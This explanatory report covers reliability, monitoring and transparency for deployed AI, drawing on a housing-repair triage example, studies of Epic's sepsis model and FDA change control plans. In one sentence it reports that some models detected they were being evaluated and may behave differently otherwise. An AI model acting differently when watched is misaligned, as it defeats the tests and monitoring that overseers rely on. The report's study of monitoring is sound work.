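# Reliability, Safety and Transparency Requirements for Deployed AI

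## What the requirements ask of an AI system in use

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The framework is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An AI system usually has a provider, which develops and supplies it, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. Providers now commonly test their systems before release, but a system that passed can still fail in use because the world, the users or the system itself may change.

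Three requirements address this problem. Continuous validation means repeatedly checking, after release, that a system still meets its stated performance for its intended use. A safety requirement obliges someone to monitor the system while it runs and bring it to a safe state when something goes wrong. A transparency requirement obliges the provider and deployer not to overstate what the system delivers. Parts of these requirements are law in some places, parts are engineering custom, and much is still only advice.

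### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

Suppose a housing association lets tenants report repairs by text message and buys a system that marks each message as urgent or routine. Urgent messages go immediately to an on-call engineer, while routine ones wait in a queue, sometimes for a week. The system runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to interpret and produce language. Before the sale, the provider tested the system on 1,000 old messages, and it marked 90 of the 100 real emergencies as urgent.

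Then the association takes over a block where many tenants are elderly or write in a second language. Few of the test messages resembled theirs, so nobody knows whether the 90% holds for them. The season also matters, because "The radiator is cold" was a routine message in June but is urgent in January. At some point the provider replaces the underlying language model with a newer one without telling its customers. The product's name and screen stay the same, so the association sees no reason to test it again.

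Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, meaning that one input can produce a range of behaviours. Even without an update, a system may label the same message urgent on Monday and routine on Tuesday. A single pass through a test set therefore records only one of the possible behaviours for each input.

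The tenants also adapt. Once they learn that the word "gas" brings somebody the same evening, some start using it in messages about dripping taps. One practitioner whom Rao and colleagues consulted used the phrase "interpretive drift" for the way people change their behaviour through using a system. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times.

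### How the requirements depend on each other

Monthly retesting would help only if somebody had written down what the system is supposed to do. A person with a spreadsheet can check the claim that it "catches nine in ten emergencies in English messages from tenants of our existing blocks", but not the claim that it provides "intelligent repair triage". The checkable claim determines what to validate and serves as the baseline for monitoring, which shows the association whether the claim still holds. When it does not, the safe state limits the harm.

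If one of these is missing, the others lose much of their use. An alarm with no prepared response warns staff but leaves them without a plan, and another of the practitioners complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Monitoring also shows whether the claim still holds. If the system turns out to catch seven in ten emergencies in the new block, the association can repair it, keep it out of that block, or stop claiming nine in ten.

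*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (the intended users, the expected inputs and the tools the system relies on) and documented evidence. The evidence stays valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged. A new model, a change to the documents the system searches, or a different software tool can invalidate it, so whoever makes the change should record it and retest whatever it affects.

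Their definition of failure covers more than wrong answers. An unauthorised action or a breach of privacy counts as a failure even if the result is correct, while a system that detects insufficient support for its conclusion and hands the case to a person has worked reliably. They also stress that failure can arise from how parts interact, even when each part works. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no component seems to have failed on its own.

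### Claims, verification and validation

Intended use means the purpose, users and setting for which the provider says the system works. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as places, weather, inputs and tasks. Engineers of self-driving cars call it the "operational design domain". For the repair system, the intended use is sorting tenants' messages for a landlord's repair desk, and the operating domain might be short text messages in English without photographs. A deployer can stay within one and go outside the other. If the association used the system to rank complaints about its staff, every message might fit the operating domain, but the purpose would fall outside the intended use.

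NIST's *Outline* (2025), the plan for a proposed international standard on AI testing, distinguishes verification from validation, two terms people often use as synonyms. It takes its definitions from ISO 9000, the family of standards on quality management. Verification checks that a product meets the specifications it was built to, while validation checks that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. The provider of the repair system can verify on its own premises that the software sorts 200 messages a minute and returns one of two labels. Validation checks whether tenants with a gas leak get an engineer in time, which requires knowledge of the user and the setting. If the specification omits tenants who write in Polish, a system can pass verification and fail validation with no fault in the code.

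NIST cautions that evaluators of AI systems will often find tendencies and likelihoods rather than the definite measures they hoped for. It also warns that results can become outdated, because a change in the environment can alter the statistics a model relies on and some systems keep learning in use.

The vocabulary is not quite settled. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for assembling evaluations, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and listed the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among the points on which it wanted comments. Providers also don't have to claim much in writing. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), another NIST draft, offers a basic template for describing a model to the public. Its fields for intended use, evaluation evidence and monitoring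 after release are all optional, though the draft includes a more detailed profile with more requirements. The draft covers only models. Amironesei and Dunietz left the documentation of whole systems to future work because they judged practice there less mature.

### The common measures of performance

The provider's test can be used to define the measures people most often quote for a system that sorts cases into two groups. Of the 1,000 test messages, 100 were urgent, and the system marked 90 of those as urgent. It also wrongly marked 45 of the 900 routine messages as urgent.

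Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the system catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of real negatives that raise no alarm, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, here 90 out of 135, or 67%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the positives are, so it can fall sharply even if the system doesn't change. If only 20 messages in 1,000 are urgent in a mild summer, the system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 18 of them and raises 49 false alarms, and positive predictive value falls to 27%. About one in four of the engineer's calls is now a real emergency, down from two in three, and the engineer may start to answer the phone more slowly.

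Many systems give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores rank the cases, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how well the scores, read as probabilities, match what happens. For example, about 30% of messages with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be urgent. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. If an update halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong, and fewer emergencies would reach the engineer if the threshold were not changed.

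### Drift, and the wait for the right answer

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can lower performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes several kinds. Feature drift, also called data drift, is a shift in the inputs compared with the training data or a reference period, as when a storm fills the inbox with messages about roofs. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer, as with the cold radiator. A monitor that compares only the wording of messages can miss concept drift completely, because the wording may stay the same.

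Prediction drift is a shift in the system's outputs. In the provider's test, the system marked 13.5% of messages as urgent. If that share rises to 25%, the system may have gone wrong, or a change in the weather may have made more messages urgent. A monitor can observe prediction drift without knowing any correct answers, but the drift does not by itself establish that performance has fallen, a point Naveed and colleagues make about proxies in general.

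Establishing that requires the ground truth, the correct answer against which to score an output. In use, it often comes late or never. The engineer who attends an urgent call learns within hours whether the message was correctly marked urgent. For a message in the routine queue, the answer arrives a week later, or when the tenant complains, or not at all if the tenant borrows a heater and gives up. So the association can count this week's false alarms and calculate positive predictive value from its ordinary records, but it has very little idea how many emergencies it missed. Sensitivity, which matters more to the tenant with the gas leak, stays unknown unless the association pays someone to check a sample of the routine messages. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good ground-truth data among the main barriers to checking whether deployed systems still function.

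Conventional software monitoring does little to fill the gap. It tracks whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how many errors it returns. Naveed and colleagues explain that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its quality declines, a pattern they call silent failure. For example, every message in the association's inbox would still get a label even if more of the labels were wrong. A later section on medical devices covers the statistical problem of deciding how large a change in the figures should count as drift.

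### Run-time monitors, safe states and fallbacks

Continuous validation works over weeks and many cases. A run-time monitor watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers a response, sometimes within a fraction of a second. In the repair system, it could be a short program that looks for "gas", "smoke" or "sparks" in any message marked routine and sends matches to a person.

A safe state is a condition in which the system causes no unacceptable risk, such as a parked car or a restored earlier version of a piece of software. The fallback is the procedure, or the simpler controller, that takes the system there. For the association, the safe state might be that a human dispatcher reads every message, and the fallback would be the switch that reroutes the inbox and the rota that schedules a dispatcher to read it. Turning the system off does not by itself create a safe state.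 If the software stops and nobody reads the inbox, the tenants are worse off than with a mediocre classifier. A fallback also becomes less reliable when nobody uses it. After two years of automatic sorting, the association may no longer employ anyone who could read 1,000 messages a day.

### What the NIST framework asks for

NIST's framework sets out these ideas officially, though it is not binding. Its chapter on trustworthy systems, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), treats validity and reliability as the basis for all the other qualities. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. It advises organisations to pair any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and to document their test methods. For safety, it recommends simulation and testing in the domain of use, real-time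 monitoring, and the ability to shut down a system, modify it or have a person intervene when it departs from its intended function.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups detailed outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation documents the system's intended purposes, intended settings and knowledge limits. Under "measure", it demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed, and monitors the system's behaviour in production. It also shows that the system can fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits", and chooses safety metrics that reflect real-time monitoring and response times to failures. Under "manage", it makes people responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results no longer fit its intended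 use, and carries out a monitoring plan that includes incident response, recovery, and ways to appeal or override the system's outputs.

NIST publishes suggested actions alongside these outcomes. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reproduces some of the safety actions. They include practising incident response, measuring how long responses and outages last, and using what happens in production to widen the range of conditions under which the system can fail safely.

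This would make a usable checklist for the housing association, but it contains no numbers. NIST states in the framework that it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so the association has to decide whether 90% sensitivity is good enough. The framework is also voluntary; binding duties come from instruments such as the EU AI Act and a White House memorandum to US federal agencies. The text is under revision. According to a later notice in the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those topics directly concerns the outcomes on validity, safe failure or monitoring.

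### How far the practice of monitoring has got

The framework calls for organisations to monitor their AI systems but does not specify how. To identify the obstacles to monitoring, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops with about 200 outside experts in April and May 2025. One included 33 experts from federal agencies, another 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues combined the workshop notes with a review of 87 papers and published the result in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

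They sort monitoring into six categories, each of which would mean something different at the repair desk:

| Category | What people monitor | At the repair desk |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of emergencies it catches |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Outages and delays in the inbox |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and how clear and good the outputs are for them | Tenants who have learned to write "gas" |
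| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | A message written to manipulate the label |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Rules on keeping tenants' messages |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing | Whether some groups of tenants always wait longer |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that research has neglected human factors. On functionality, the practitioners seemed less troubled by what to measure than by where to set the baseline, what deviation should trigger a review, and how to notice that a model has gone stale.

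Across all six categories, the experts reported a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. Another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" This is partly because good monitoring depends on the use, and a metric that suits a repair desk may be useless to a bank. Monitoring also costs money and can intrude on people whose messages are logged. The relevant information is often split between organisations. The provider of the repair system knows when it changed the model, and the association knows that the engineer found nothing wrong at number 14, but they have no settled channel and little incentive to tell each other. The attendees did not agree on who should do the monitoring.

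These findings are testimony about the state of the field in the first half of 2025 and do not amount to an audit. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, two reviewers coded the statements into themes, and the literature search stopped at June 2025. Nobody measured whether any monitoring method works.

Naveed and colleagues address that question more directly, and their November 2026 review gives little reason to think the complaint is out of date. Of their 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. They found no formal evaluation for 45 of these, an evaluation offline or under controlled conditions for 24, and an evaluation in live production for nine. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, which includes the repair system's language model. Most of that evidence comes from outside academic research, and much of it consists of vendors' claims about their own products.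 Software now does much of the observing and detecting, but setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them still take a lot of human work.

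## A hospital sepsis model that performed worse than its vendor reported

The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, is an exception to this shortage of evidence because independent teams have tested it on the records of more than a million hospital visits. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that damages the patient's organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell when a patient is developing sepsis, so a few hours' warning would be very useful.

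### The model and its alerts

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It was a penalized logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact about a patient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk of sepsis. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula fits the quirks of its training data less closely. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the inputs included demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data.

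The software calculated a score between 0 and 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose a threshold, and the medical team received an alert when a patient's score passed it. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, including the University of Michigan's, where Karandeep Singh chaired a committee overseeing machine learning. Nobody outside Epic had checked the performance of the product the hospital was paying for, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

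### The test at Michigan

Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues published their check in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that definition, 2,552 stays (6.6%) involved sepsis.

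The model's AUC was 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes this as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, which is easy to misread. It means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

To count alerts, the team used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. At that setting 18% of patients triggered an alert, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Scaled to 1,000 hospital stays, the result looks like this:

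| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

If the sepsis rate is rounded up to 7%, the model correctly flagged 23 patients in every 1,000 and missed 47 who had sepsis. Counting each patient once, about one alert in eight was correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. If clinicians had responded every time the score exceeded 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

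The table still overstates the model's usefulness, because clinicians had spotted many of these patients without it. Of the 843 cases the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Per 1,000 stays, that is about five patients for 180 alerts. Of the 1,709 cases the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, and roughly 680 did not. A good warning might therefore have helped some 870 patients, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

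### Why the two sets of figures differed

Singh and Epic had measured different things, beginning with the ground truth, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh explained that the model had, in effect, learned to predict the cases clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them. Labelling cases this way poorly represents patients whose sepsis nobody noticed in time, who are the patients a hospital buys such a model to help.

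The definition of sepsis can greatly change a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of the same model by Cull and colleagues at another site. That study defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

The timing of a warning also affects whether it is useful. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders an antibiotic at 2:00 p.m., and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 6:00 p.m. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score may jump at 2:15 p.m. In a validation, that jump counts as a warning almost four hours ahead, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

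A later Michigan analysis examined how much of the model's apparent skill came from this. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), it covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.62 at baseline to 0.47, no better than chance, when the analysis included only predictions made before treatment began.

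Differences between hospitals account for some of the rest. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 encounters, and finds an AUC of 0.65. Its index of heterogeneity is 99.7%, meaning almost none of the variation between the results is due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital.

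### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings and called the study's configuration hypothetical, in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while doctors and nurses on the ward would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. Each health system has to tune the threshold before going live. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients the model would have identified, and said customers had "complete transparency" into how it worked.

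The point about tuning is fair for the false alarms, but it does not explain the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. The 183 patients also count in the model's favor, though staff would have had to evaluate about 38 patients for each one.

As evidence of benefit, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. The study by Cull and colleagues mentioned above compared the periods before and after a hospital introduced alerts and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues are wary of that number because the study selected patients by billing codes. Staff who are watching for sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment doesn't improve.

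### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022, addressing several of the criticisms. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. A spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped the company choose it. Sepsis-3 still depends on what clinicians do. Researchers usually infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treats does not count as a case.

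The first results were good. In a 2025 study of a safety-net hospital's emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi measured an AUC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for the original. The largest test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had trained the model locally and put it into use. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the cases:

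| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis rate among encounters analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alerts were correct. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy on a test that version 1 had failed, in which Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff for predictions earlier, to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Its AUCs on that test were 0.80 to 0.90.

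The thresholds differ so much that a score of 14 at Michigan is equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have faced many more alerts at Michigan's. MetroHealth has the best AUC but not the best positive predictive value, because so few of its patients have sepsis.

The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that window. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

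Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, from March to August 2024. The software stored its scores without showing them to anyone, so they could not influence treatment. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. Under Sepsis-3, the threshold with the best balance caught 82% of cases, a median of 3.4 hours ahead, and flagged 21% of all encounters. About 11% of those flags were correct, and no threshold raised that share above 50%.

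The timing problem also partly remains. When the team discarded every score after the first order for a lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. Doctors often use this blood test when they suspect sepsis. Discarding scores after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures measure how well the highest score from each patient's stay predicted sepsis, but ward staff see alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters on 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. They used version 2 without local training and also ran it silently.

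At the patient level, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. The researchers then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. By this measure, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap to how the usual method selects scores. For patients who developed sepsis, the method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay are not counted. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise false alarms about them.

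Other teams reported higher hour-by-hour AUCs. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for sepsis within eight. The Tufts result may be lower partly because the model was untrained or because of how the team averaged over the hours. Results for the alerts differ less. At the four sites, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

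Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones about the same patient for some hours, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and muting then hides the later, correct alert. If a hospital tests the model without muting and then turns muting on, it hasn't tested the system its nurses use.

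### What checking at each hospital would catch

Epic now says local training addresses differences between sites. A spokesperson told TechTarget in 2026 that the current model has localization built in and that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems. The results are consistent with Epic's account, but they don't show how much local training contributes, because all four systems had trained the model locally and Wong and colleagues could not determine how it performs without that step. At Tufts, the version without local training reached 0.86 by patient, in the middle of the range Wong and colleagues reported. The evidence for choosing the threshold locally is much stronger than the evidence for local training.

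Either way, a hospital has to test the model on its own patients. If Michigan had run version 1 silently for a few months before adopting it, it could have discovered most of what the 2021 paper reported, including an AUC far below the advertised range and 158 false alarms per 1,000 stays. It could also have counted how many alerts arrived before the doctors had acted. It could then have turned the product down, or given the alerts to one small team with time to follow them up. The work is fairly simple; for the later Michigan analysis, the hospital's system had already stored the scores, and the researchers only had to pull the data.

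Checks after adoption are meant to detect changes in performance, since the patients, the threshold and the version of the model can all change. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC each week for six months and found no drift. Live alerts make these checks harder because they change what clinicians do, which changes the records used as ground truth. The section on medical devices covers this problem.

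Small hospitals may see too few sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. If a hospital sees 60 cases in a year and measures a sensitivity of 33%, the true figure probably lies between 21% and 45%. That range is narrow enough to reject a claimed sensitivity of 60%, but too wide to detect a modest decline from one year to the next.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their health records in 2024. Among those users, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after launch. For most or all of their models, 71% had evaluated accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 58% had done evaluation or monitoring after launch. *Uptake of Generative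 AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question concerned evaluation on data from the respondent's own hospital or health system.

These are self-reported answers, usually from the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals approached did not respond. Another 15% of the hospitals that used predictive AI did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy. A hospital could answer "yes" after a silent trial of several months or after an afternoon of checking results in a spreadsheet. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI and less likely to report testing it locally.

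*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the sepsis model, and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Some of the latter may have tested version 1 and been satisfied, since its AUC was 0.84 at one of the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, although it was only 0.65 at another.

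## Medical AI devices: planned updates and the statistics of monitoring

Epic's second sepsis model beat its first at all four health systems that compared them, but a retrained model can also be worse than the one it replaces. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of a device. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA received the application for Tempus ECG-PH, machine-learning software that notifies doctors of possible pulmonary hypertension, in November 2025 and cleared the software in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). A company that retrains its model every few months can't wait nine months for each version.

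FDA also authorised Tempus's predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes its future updates and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan once, together with the device, and the manufacturer can then release any update that follows the plan without a new application.

### What a change control plan contains

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

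The first part of a plan describes the modifications. FDA asks for a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each one, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make the change, whether software or people will apply it, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, though it suggests setting limits on how much they can change.

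The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails these criteria because of a fault in the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

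FDA illustrates this with an invented device that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The retrained model catches 455 of 500 episodes, or 91%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.5% to 93.5%, which is above the 87% limit, so the model passes. If it had caught 91 of 100 episodes, its sensitivity would also have been 91%, but the model would have failed because the interval would have started at about 85%.

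In a second version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but it has to submit a new application because the plan did not include this ability or any method of testing it.

Changes that may fit in a plan include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding a simple input such as the patient's age. A manufacturer may also plan to tune the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device must stay within its intended use, and FDA expects most changes to the indications (which patients and conditions the device is for) to be too hard to assess in advance.

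Small losses could still add up over several updates. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, sensitivity could fall by five points in five updates without any version failing. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it. It also asks how they will keep developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse, since a model can come to fit the test set without getting better at the task.

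If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The guidance is much less strict about approved updates that go wrong in use. Its last sample question about monitoring is whether there will be criteria or a plan for rolling the device back to an earlier version, "if applicable".

### A plan for retraining ECG software

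In January 2026, FDA cleared AliveCor software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs). According to Innolitics (2026), a firm that republishes FDA's device summaries, the software has one mode for patients with symptoms and another, designed to raise fewer false alarms, for patients without them. A physician must review its output before anyone acts on it.

AliveCor's plan covers only one kind of change, which is retraining the model and replacing its weights (the numbers it has learned from data). The company may not change the architecture (the structure in which those numbers are arranged). For example, AliveCor could use the plan to retrain the same network on more recordings of a rare rhythm, but not to switch to a different type of network.

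AliveCor tested the original version on stored ECGs and did no clinical testing. It ran the software on 1 million ECGs from 400,000 patients and measured sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, along with errors in heart rate and in the timing of the heartbeat's phases. Updates are easy to check this way, because the company can run an old and a new version on the same recordings overnight. However, such a test cannot show whether physicians will respond differently to the new version's output.

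Few manufacturers have used these plans so far, according to research cited in IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026). The research covered devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 and suggested that as yet unidentified barriers may be limiting adoption.

### Rules on monitoring after authorisation

A change control plan governs updates, but a device can get worse without being updated. FDA has no general rule requiring manufacturers to measure how accurate an AI device remains in use. It has required this for some types of device, including software that predicts or diagnoses sepsis.

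FDA (2024) created that category when it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. The order requires the manufacturer to have a plan for regularly assessing performance in real use. The plan must include methods for detecting changes, tracing their sources and judging their effect on safety, and a procedure for telling users how well the device currently performs. The same conditions apply to later devices of this type.

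The ImmunoScore shows that such a plan has to look for differences in how inputs are measured, even when the algorithm is locked and does not change in use. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024) reports that Prenosis validated the device on 746 patients at three sites and measured an AUC of 0.81, against a target of more than 0.75. Two of the device's 22 inputs are blood markers that the sites did not routinely measure, so Prenosis had a reference laboratory measure them in frozen samples. Hospitals that use the device will test fresh blood on their own machines, and the results may differ slightly.

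The device is also only for patients whose doctor has ordered a blood culture. If a hospital starts ordering cultures for milder cases, sepsis will be rarer among the patients who get a score, and positive predictive value will fall.

FDA has considered broader monitoring but has not yet required it. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they respond when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025, and FDA said that the request did not propose policy.

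When IntuitionLabs reviewed the position in September 2026, a January 2025 guidance document recommending that manufacturers have a monitoring plan was still a draft. One industry group had asked FDA to revise it and hold another round of comments. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, again stating that it was not proposing policy. FDA has suggested in a slide presentation that it could require monitoring plans for such devices, as it did for sepsis software. The European Union imposes general duties to monitor devices after sale, which a later section covers.

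### What recalls and incident reports reveal

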